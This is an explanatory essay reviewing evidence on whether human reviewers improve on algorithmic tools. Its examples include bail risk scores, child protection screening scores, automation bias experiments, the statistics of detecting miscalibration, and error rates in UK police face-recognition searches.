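Angelova and colleagues also examined how judges ruled after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Angelova and colleagues attribute this to a reaction to a vivid but uninformative event. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) offers another reading, in which such a crime draws public attention to lenient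 judges and makes the next release riskier for the judge's career.

### Recommendations as cover in Kentucky

Albright's study separates a tool's prediction from its recommendation. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In early 2011, a pretrial officer phoned a judge, described the case and, if it came up, gave the defendant's risk level as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the scoring method stayed the same.

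Albright examined about 131,000 cases and compared the low- and moderate-risk groups, which got this recommendation, with the high-risk group, which did not. Release without money bail rose by about 50 per cent in the low and moderate groups. The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, so it should have had no effect if judges used the tool only for its predictions.

Part of this rise came from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the level in about 80 per cent of cases. She based this on how sharply their decisions changed at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. After allowing for this, the recommendation raised release without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the cut-off for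 high risk. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this explanation but do not rule out all the others. After the reform, judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation. A few words such as "flight risk" were enough, but even that might have deterred a judge deciding in minutes over the phone. Judges may also simply have deferred to the legislature.

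A survey offers a little indirect support for the idea that scores give officials cover against blame. In *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025) gave hypothetical cases to 146 people who work in American criminal courts. Adding structured guidelines did not change how likely they were to release the defendant, possibly because no one would be blamed if a hypothetical defendant absconded. But only about a dozen of the respondents were judges.

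Albright measured what judges decided, not whether they were right. Under the mid-Atlantic estimate of p, most overrides are mistakes, so anything that discourages them should improve accuracy. But a judge who follows recommendations to avoid blame will also follow them when the score misses a decisive fact, such as a defendant's broken leg.

Jail populations also changed less than the bail figures might suggest. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms built on risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. One possible reason for the small effect in Kentucky is that many people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of research on these tools reports that Kentucky's tool increased racial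 disparities in pretrial release.

Kentucky has also tried automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge's decision. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) finds that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43 per cent and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points, with a small and statistically insignificant rise in new arrests. Restoring a judge's review would be worthwhile only if it prevented a good share of those missed appearances without detaining many more people.

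### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

One reason was age. Young people score high because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges were often lenient with them. These decisions look bad by the override formula. Yet judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people seem less to blame, and a sentencing judge may weigh blame as well as risk. When a decision has several legitimate aims, the rate of reoffending after an override can't show whether the override was a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore chose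 to study bail, since the law in their city allows bail judges to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested.

### The judge in Dane County

The results of the randomised trial in Dane County contrasted with those of the mid-Atlantic study. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the PSA did not detectably improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions. They also found that following the PSA's recommendations alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw the PSA.

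The trial had only one judge, who may be one of the 10 per cent. That judge also had more information than the mid-Atlantic judges, because lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job and family in court. The tool also came from elsewhere, which should make it easier to improve on.

Leniency is another possible explanation, since that judge's overrides were more often lenient than strict. Suppose a tool recommends cash bail for 100 people, 30 of whom would miss court. A judge who knows nothing about them and gives all 100 a signature bond is right 70 times, so p is 0.7. When most defendants would return to court and both kinds of error count equally, a lenient judge will outperform a stricter tool without being any better at recognising who is risky. The mid-Atlantic study removed this advantage by comparing judge and tool at the same release rate, so the two results may not conflict.

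### Child protection teams in Colorado

The best evidence that people and a tool can do better together comes from a county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) ran a randomised trial there from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children. The team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child in a random half of families, and workers recorded doing so in at least 73 per cent of cases. The team saw no score for the other half.

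The score predicts whether the agency will place the child in foster care within two years, mostly from the family's past contact with the agency. It does not use the allegation the team is meeting to discuss. The tool also makes no recommendation, so the team has nothing to override.

The researchers measured outcomes using statewide hospital records rather than the agency's own decisions. They counted six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect.

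| Kind of visit | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six outcomes that Grimon and Mills had specified in advance fell, but none of the falls passes the usual test of significance (a p-value below 0.05). That includes the 21 per cent fall in injuries that the paper's abstract highlights. An index combining the six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but they had not specified in advance how to combine them. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent. This result is much stronger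 statistically, though they had not planned to test it. Overall, a real benefit is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

The teams got this result by changing which children they investigated at any given score. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the tool, and a child with a score of 20 was hardly more likely to get a visit than a child with a low one. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later hospital visits were less frequent when the team had seen the score. Because these families were not investigated, the difference suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. With the tool, investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it.

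Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. The meeting notes partly support this. When teams had the tool, their notes more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new" and "prior" that relate the present report to the past. Nearly all the benefit was in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding the teams to think about family history.

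The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills simulated one by assuming that the tool would investigate the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They assumed that no harm would follow when the tool skipped a child whom workers had investigated, which favours the tool, and they tried a range of benefits for cases where it investigated a child whom workers had skipped. Under realistic assumptions, the teams with the tool did slightly better than the simulated tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills also examined whether the county should have made its teams investigate every child with a very high score. Among children who scored 20 and whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool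 and only 0.1 above with it, so teams with the tool were already catching most of the cases that such a rule would have caught. The paper's claim that people and the tool together would outperform automation is plausible, but it rests on calculations like these rather than a direct test.

In the simulation, relying on the tool alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did without it. But workers without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared when workers had the tool. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

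The trial doesn't test whether the tool works in a new population, because the developers trained the tool on about 500,000 records from across the state, including the county's own. Those records dated from 2010 to 2014, so the trial does show that the score was still useful six or more years later. The study belongs to a research programme led in part by the tool's main developer, which is a reason to repeat it independently. A similar trial in another agency could not reliably detect effects on later outcomes, because the pandemic disrupted it and families could switch groups when someone reported them again.

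### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

For a time, software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, miscalculated some of the inputs to the county's child protection screening tool, so the staff who handle calls saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Grimon and Mills cite the study as evidence that experts can partly make up for an algorithm's errors.

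Staff partly corrected a real failure here, but a change of population causes a different kind. The glitch produced a score that did not match the family's file, which staff could read. When a tool moves to a new county, its inputs can all be correct while its weights are wrong for the people there. The score then matches the file, and a worker can find the error only by knowing what usually happens to such families in that county.

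Allegheny's staff also reduced a racial disparity in investigations. Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points with the tool alone, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. The smaller gap does not by itself prove that staff made better decisions, because that depends on which children were in danger.

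### Information, time, colleagues and feedback

The Colorado teams seem to have used their tool well, while most of the mid-Atlantic judges used theirs badly. The settings differ in so many ways that we can't confidently attribute this to any single difference.

| | Mid-Atlantic bail | Kentucky bail | Colorado child protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool provides | Scores and a recommendation | A risk level and, from June 2011, a recommendation in most cases | A score |
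| Main facts outside the tool | Charge details, address, officer's concerns | Account of the incident | The new allegation |
| Time | Hearing under five minutes | A few minutes by phone | At least 15 minutes in a quarter of cases |
| Who decides | One judge | One judge | About five workers, who must agree |

The best-supported explanation for why some reviewers improve on a score is that they have information it lacks. The Colorado workers always had an important fact that the tool didn't have, and they knew this because their training had covered what the score left out. But this information isn't enough if the reviewer can't tell which parts of it matter. The weaker mid-Atlantic judges had the same written reports as the better ones and did worse when they departed from their usual habits.

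None of these studies varied the time available. The Colorado tool helped most in long discussions, but the teams talked longer about harder cases, so the benefit may come from the difficulty of the cases rather than the time. A trial could test this by giving some judges ten minutes and others three, but permission would be hard to get in a busy court.

The case for group discussion is also mostly conjecture. Teams made all the Colorado decisions, so there were no individual decisions to compare them with. Larger teams had somewhat larger gains in equity on some measures, but team size was not randomly assigned, and the researchers could not detect a difference in children's health. Laboratory studies can compare groups with individuals, though with much less at stake.

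Recommendations might also affect whether people improve on a score. The Colorado score gave workers information about a family's past without recommending a decision, whereas the bail tools made a recommendation that a judge had to accept or reject. Albright shows that a recommendation changes decisions, but no study here compares the error rates of reviewers who see only a score with those of reviewers who also see a recommendation.

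Feedback is the least studied of all. Raji and Liu assume in their model, but did not observe, that a judge relies less on a tool after seeing it make mistakes. In a bail court, a judge may learn that a recommendation to release someone was wrong, but never that a recommendation to detain someone was. Judges who learn from this feedback would gradually lose trust in the tool's lenient recommendations but not in its strict ones.

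That may help explain why experienced judges in the mid-Atlantic city did no better than new ones. In Colorado, the tool's benefit was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial. The estimates are imprecise, but they show no sign that the teams were learning either. The researchers found the benefit in hospital records that the teams deciding which families to visit could not see.

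## Whether reviewers notice that a score is wrong

A reviewer who never sees outcome records has to use the case file to recognise a wrong score. Much of the early research on how well people notice a machine's errors came from aviation, where pilots had come to rely on automated aids.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, a judge might set cash bail because of a high score even though the file shows that the court has dismissed the pending charge that raised the score. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool gave no warning of it. For example, a clerk's search might miss a charge in another state, resulting in a low score, and the judge might not look further.

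In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in a simple flight simulation. Some participants monitored the instruments unaided, while others had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce. They also followed its wrong instructions, even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

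*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports two explanations from this literature. People assume that automated systems are better than they are, and they avoid the effort of finding and weighing other information. In the flight simulation, anyone who checked the instruments would have caught the error, but a judge with a badly calibrated risk score has no comparable instrument to check it against.

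### A score against a written evaluation

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether public decision-makers show the same bias. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to follow. A random half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half were told that consultants had produced them.

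| Participants | Followed the lowest score when it came from an algorithm | Followed it when it came from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, which is the opposite of automation bias as the researchers defined it.

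These results are less reassuring than they seem. The experiments measured whether the word "algorithm" gives a score extra influence, not whether people can tell that a score is wrong. The task did not establish whether the score or the written evaluation was right. The instructions claimed that the scores were 95 per cent accurate, and if that was true, the large majority who went by the written evaluation may well have dismissed the wrong teacher. The conflict between the sources was also easy to see in a three-row table, whereas an official with a full caseload usually has to look for the contradiction and makes an error of omission by not looking.

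The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent dismissed her when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one.

The evidence for selective adherence is weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042, or 0.083 two-sided). Most of it came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the scores, for whom the figures were 12.9 and 6.2 per cent. For those who thought that an algorithm had produced them, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The study is too small to show that the effect depends on the source, but it provides little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm.

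The pattern reversed among the civil servants. They dismissed the low-scoring teacher 5.0 per cent of the time when she had a Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent when she had a Dutch one. They answered the survey in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had chosen which benefit applications to check using an algorithm that took nationality into account, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination and wary of algorithms. It fits this explanation that the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants were.

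In the scandal, tax officials checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask for more information, yet the Dutch data protection authority found that their investigations were discriminatory too. This suggests that people who reject a dubious score in a survey may not do so at work.

### Recruiters, bankers and admissions officers

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) introduces an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on human oversight in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some got recommendations from an ordinary AI system that discriminated, and others got them from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.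 The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but not nationality bias.

Review failed here because recruiters saw individual cases, and discrimination, like poor calibration, shows up in rates across many cases. A recruiter who sees a recommendation to hire a man over a woman cannot tell from that case alone whether the system discriminates, because the man may be the better candidate. Replacing the system helped reduce gender discrimination, but adding a reviewer did not.

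The professionals' decisions reflected their own preferences about as much with the AI as without it. This matters for policy because, as the European Commission notes, the right response depends on people's motives. Restrictions make sense if people use AI to discriminate on purpose, but people who mean well and can't see the problem need help.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment on real admissions decisions at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different years of past applications to predict an applicant's chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. Those scores differed by about two points on average. The researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions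 officers saw for each applicant.

Among applicants with two different scores, the admission rate rose by only 0.42 percentage points when officers saw the higher one, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions depended little on which score the officers saw, and that the study rules out effects larger than about one percentage point.

But the study can't exclude an effect of one percentage point, which would be large at a university this selective. Applicants with two different scores had about a 4 per cent chance of admission when officers saw the lower one, so an increase of one percentage point would raise their chances by a quarter.

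The result also does not show that officers recognised bad scores. They may have paid little attention to any score, in which case a good one would have influenced them no more than a bad one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their design whether this happened or whether officers used the scores but discounted small differences. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. Few bail judges have as much other material to read or as much freedom to ignore a score.

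### What a low override rate shows

Prison staff in Catalonia reportedly disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and violence, in only 3.2 per cent of cases. This rate does not prove that staff defer to the tool, or that the tool is nearly always right.

In each of three hypothetical prisons, staff review 1,000 ratings and override 32 of them. Each rating is either right or wrong, and an override makes a wrong rating right or a right one wrong.

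| | Tool's errors | Errors that staff correct | Right ratings that staff overturn | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful staff | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor tool, staff who catch only glaring errors | 200 | 32 | 0 | 168 |
| Poor tool, staff who override at random | 200 | 6 | 26 | 220 |

All three prisons would report a disagreement rate of 3.2 per cent, even though review works perfectly in the first and makes things worse in the third.

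If the staff override 3.2 per cent of ratings, they can have corrected errors in at most 3.2 per cent of cases. If a separate test showed that the tool was wrong in 20 per cent of cases, at least 16.8 per cent of the final ratings would still be wrong. Without such a test, we cannot tell whether 3.2 per cent is too low. A high override rate does not prove that review is good either, since the mid-Atlantic bail judges overrode their tool far more often and were probably wrong most of the time.

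An override rate can also understate disagreement. When the staff who review a rating also answer the questions behind it, they can settle a doubtful answer to get the rating they think is right, and the records will show agreement. To tell whether reviewers accept scores out of deference or because the scores are accurate, an agency needs either data on outcomes or cases where the correct score is already known, like those affected by the software fault in Allegheny County.

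### Cases unlike the training data

In experiments where the correct answer is known, the results for human review are mostly discouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* similarly concludes that people tend to reduce a system's accuracy in tasks where it exceeds human expertise.

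This might not apply to a tool that has moved to a new population. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) point out that experiments usually test people and models on cases drawn at random from the same data that trained the model. The model should do worse on unfamiliar cases, and people might notice that the patterns it learned no longer hold.

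To test this, they trained three models and left one kind of case out of each model's training data:

- Using only defendants aged 25 or over, a model predicted whether someone released before trial would be rearrested or miss court.
- Another predicted reoffending within two years, from the records of COMPAS defendants aged 26 or over.
- The third read online biographies of at least 281 characters and guessed which of five professions the person had.

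Each task had 1,296 participants in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person judged ten cases of the kind in the training data and ten of the kind left out of it. One group worked without the model's help, so its accuracy could be compared with the model's.

| | Familiar cases: people alone | Familiar cases: model | Unfamiliar cases: people alone | Unfamiliar cases: model |
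|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people helped by a model did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On young defendants, they did about as well as the model but never significantly better, even though the models were right about these defendants only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

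People seem to have caught up with the models mostly because the models got worse. In the pretrial task, Liu, Lai and Tan found that participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. This doesn't show that participants were better at spotting the model's mistakes in unfamiliar cases, because the same drop appeared in the group that worked without help, whose guesses were compared with predictions they never saw.

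In the pretrial task, seeing the model's predictions for young defendants led participants to make more of the same mistakes as the model than participants who saw no predictions. Some participants could also change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. They were more likely to find the model's help useful, but were no more accurate.

A pilot study with 15 people suggests why reviewers' disagreements with the model helped so little. Participants tended to reject a prediction when the reasons for it clashed with their intuitions. One thought a drug offence was too minor to count against a defendant, and another could not see why a violent charge would make a violation less likely. Such clashes can occur whether or not the model was trained on the population, so they are a poor guide to when it has stopped working.

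According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a similar test by Chiang and Yin in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) found that people relied on a model more for unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate.

The biographies offer a possible explanation. Participants agreed with the model slightly more often on the short ones, and Liu, Lai and Tan suggest that people relied on it when the text was too short for them to decide with confidence. A case that is unfamiliar to a model may also be hard for the reviewer. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Zhang found that lay people were particularly likely to rely too much on AI recommendations in difficult decisions and after repeated use. A judge might therefore rely most on a score for a defendant who has just moved to the county and has no local record, although the tool may also have the least information about that defendant.

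Very few experiments have changed the population while people review a model. In 2022, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* described such work as rare and cited only these two studies. In a later study, *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues propose that people adjust a model's predictions by too similar an amount in familiar and unfamiliar cases. Suppose a model's predictions are 2 points too low for familiar cases and 12 points too low for unfamiliar ones. A reviewer who adds 6 points to every prediction makes the familiar ones worse and corrects only half the error in the unfamiliar ones.

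We cannot infer much about judges from any of this. Liu, Lai and Tan acknowledge that their participants do not represent judges, and those participants had only seven facts about each defendant. A judge who can read a police report and hear from a defence lawyer has more chances to find a reason to doubt the score, although most of the mid-Atlantic judges used their extra information badly.

### Signs that people use instead of outcomes

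People who don't learn whether a model was right look for other signs that they can trust it. In three randomised experiments in Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, people judged the model by how often it agreed with them on decisions they felt confident about.

A judge cannot test an imported tool well by checking whether it agrees with her where she is most confident. She is most confident about defendants with no record or a very long one, and almost any tool will agree with her about those, so this agreement is little evidence that the tool is accurate for the defendants in between. The tool may also reflect an outdated belief that she holds, such as that homeless defendants will miss court, and its agreement with her will then make her trust a wrong score.

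A model's confidence can also mislead reviewers. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Many models remain confident about cases unlike any in their training data, so reviewers may make less effort on the cases that most need checking. The participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overestimated the quality of their own information. People can therefore give a model too little weight overall and still fail to check it when it is confidently wrong.

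Showing reviewers how uncertain a prediction is does not necessarily make them rely on it less. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) showed people the spread of plausible outcomes under a model. Seeing it moved their answers closer to the model's prediction, however wide the spread was. A wide spread should have given them more reason to rely on their own judgment.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) found that people who could see how a model worked were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This might be less of a problem for the PSA, which has only nine factors, but the finding is a reason to test whether a readable tool helps judges find errors.

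More effort from reviewers may not help either. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes experiments in which nurses assessed patients with AI predictions. The nurses did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The researchers suspect that the predictions changed how the nurses thought about the patients, and do not think the nurses were lazy or had handed the decision to the AI.

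### How many outcomes it takes

Even an unbiased reviewer who learned every outcome would struggle to notice that a tool was badly calibrated. Suppose a tool gives each defendant in a group a 20 per cent chance of missing court, but the true figure in this county is 30 per cent. A judge releases 50 of them, and 15 miss court instead of the predicted 10.

To decide whether five extra failures mean anything, the judge needs to know how much the number varies by chance. If the tool is right and the cases are independent, the standard deviation of the number of failures among n people with predicted risk p is:

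√(n · p · (1 − p))

For 50 people who each have a 20 per cent risk, the predicted number of failures is 10, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Fifteen failures is therefore 1.8 standard deviations above the prediction. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard deviations before they take it as evidence that something is wrong.

| Outcomes | Failures the tool predicts | Failures at the true rate | Gap in standard deviations |
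|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 15 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 40 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 7.9 |

With 1,000 outcomes the error is clear. With 50, the judge would see 15 failures on average, and may see fewer. There must be at least 16 for a gap of two standard deviations, and the chance of that is 43 per cent, so a judge who applied this test would miss the problem more often than not.

A judge who already had doubts would not learn much more. Fifteen failures in 50 are about four times as likely if the true rate is 30 per cent as if it is 20. If she initially gave a one in ten chance that the rate was 30 per cent, she should now put it at about three in ten, so the tool's estimate of 20 per cent would still be more likely to be right than wrong.

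To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting this error with the same test, she would need about 190 outcomes. If the true rate were 25 per cent, she would need about 730. Errors are even harder to detect when the outcome is rare. If a tool predicts a 5 per cent risk of violence and the true risk is 7.5 per cent, the error is proportionally the same as in the original example, but detecting it would take about 960 outcomes.

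Suppose the judge hears 600 cases a year, a fifth of the defendants have the score in question, and she releases three-quarters of those. That gives her 90 outcomes a year, so reaching 190 would take over two years, and by then the county may have a new reminder service or a new tool. She would also have to record every score and find out what happened at hearings that other judges may have held.

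Even then, her count could mislead her. If a bus strike makes eight people miss court in the same week, the cases are not independent, and gaps due to chance will be larger than the formula allows for. She also has outcomes only for the people she released, which can hide the error completely, as in the county with no bus.

Ten judges with the same caseload would together produce 190 outcomes in about eleven weeks. Each judge would have seen at most about 20 of them, and in 20 outcomes the tool's error amounts to two extra missed hearings.

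## Checking a face match and checking a legal citation

A judge who doubts a risk score cannot look up whether the defendant will come to court, because the hearing has not happened yet. Other tools produce outputs that are already true or false. If a language model cites a case, a lawyer can look it up within minutes. If face recognition software links a burglar on camera to a man with a police record, a detective can compare the two faces. That comparison cannot settle who the burglar was, so the detective also has to find out where the man was that night. A reviewer can correct an output only if someone can check it before the decision and actually does so.

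### How police search for a face

British police run around 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a photo of an unknown person, such as a frame from a doorbell camera. The software extracts features from the face, compares them with those of every stored photo and gives each pair a similarity score. It then lists the most similar people, and can leave out anyone whose score is below a threshold.

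A trained operator compares the listed faces with the submitted photo. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer checks it again. Officers must treat the match as intelligence, not evidence, and corroborate it before they act.

Without a threshold, the software always puts somebody at the top of the list, even if police have never photographed the person they are looking for. Testers therefore measure both how often a search finds a person who is in the collection and how often a search for a person who is not in it returns someone else above the threshold.

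### Ten strangers in ten million photos

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A search compares one face with every photo in the collection, so the expected number of wrong matches is the size of the collection times the false match rate:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the burglar is in the collection and the software finds him, he is one of eleven people above the threshold. Otherwise, the list contains only the ten strangers, and the police cannot tell from it which is the case.

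Small error rates can be far too high for a search. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites one algorithm with a false match rate of 0.025 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for Black women, 2.5 and 10 times the rate for white men. The association stresses that none of these rates exceeds 0.1 per cent. That may be good enough to check one traveller against one passport, but searching ten million photos of Black women at the 0.1 per cent rate would produce 10,000 wrong matches, so searches need much stricter thresholds.

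A larger collection also makes wrong matches more convincing. The US standards agency NIST (2019) found that scores tend to rise with the size of the collection, because larger collections contain more people who look alike.

### From volunteers to doorbell cameras

In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the face-search software used with the Police National Database, made by the German company Cognitec. The test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos. The table shows how often a search found a volunteer who was in the collection, and how often it returned a stranger when the volunteer was not in the collection.

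| Threshold | Right person found | Stranger returned: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

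A strict threshold removes the wrong matches, but the software still finds people from some groups more often than others. At a threshold of 0.90, it found 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of white volunteers and 87 per cent of Black volunteers.

The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. On these figures, that suggests police use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the collection returned someone else.

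Real searches differ from the test in several ways, most of which make the task harder. The volunteers' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition* reports that inspectors later found police submitting blurred photos and frames with several faces. The volunteers' reference photos also came from the same 2022 project as most of the photos used to search for them, so the test provides little evidence about searches for people who have aged since their arrest.

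The police's collection of 19 million photos is about 106 times larger than the test collection. At a threshold of 0.80, the test produced at least 0.027 wrong matches per search, so a collection that size with the test's mix of people would produce nearly three per search. The true figure could be quite different, because the test collection had equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups, and the police's does not.

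The mix of people the police search for also affects who is wrongly matched. The laboratory reweighted its searches to match arrests in England and Wales, where Black women are about 1 per cent of the people arrested in the groups it studied. At a threshold of 0.70, they made up 9 per cent of the strangers at the top of the list. White men were 69 per cent of arrests and 29 per cent of those strangers. The risk falls on people whose photos the police already hold, since a wrong match does no harm to the unknown person on camera.

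These results are for one version of one product. NIST found in 2019 that most algorithms had demographic differences, but that the size of the differences depended on the algorithm, the use and the data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, that summarises how error rates vary by age, sex and race, but it covers comparisons between two photos, not searches. A presentation by Grother, who works on NIST's tests, shows large gains in accuracy between 2017 and 2026 and lists the use of old algorithms as a risk. The police were running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the outlet that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

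### Why reviewers repeat the software's mistakes

The Home Office responded to the test results by saying that two people look at every match. But the software has searched millions of faces for the ones most like the suspect's, so the strangers it wrongly returns are also the ones a person is most likely to mistake for the suspect.

Suppose an operator mistakes one in a thousand random strangers for the suspect, but one in five of the lookalikes that the software picks out. With ten lookalikes on the list, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If the operator did as well with lookalikes as with random strangers, the chance would be 1 per cent.

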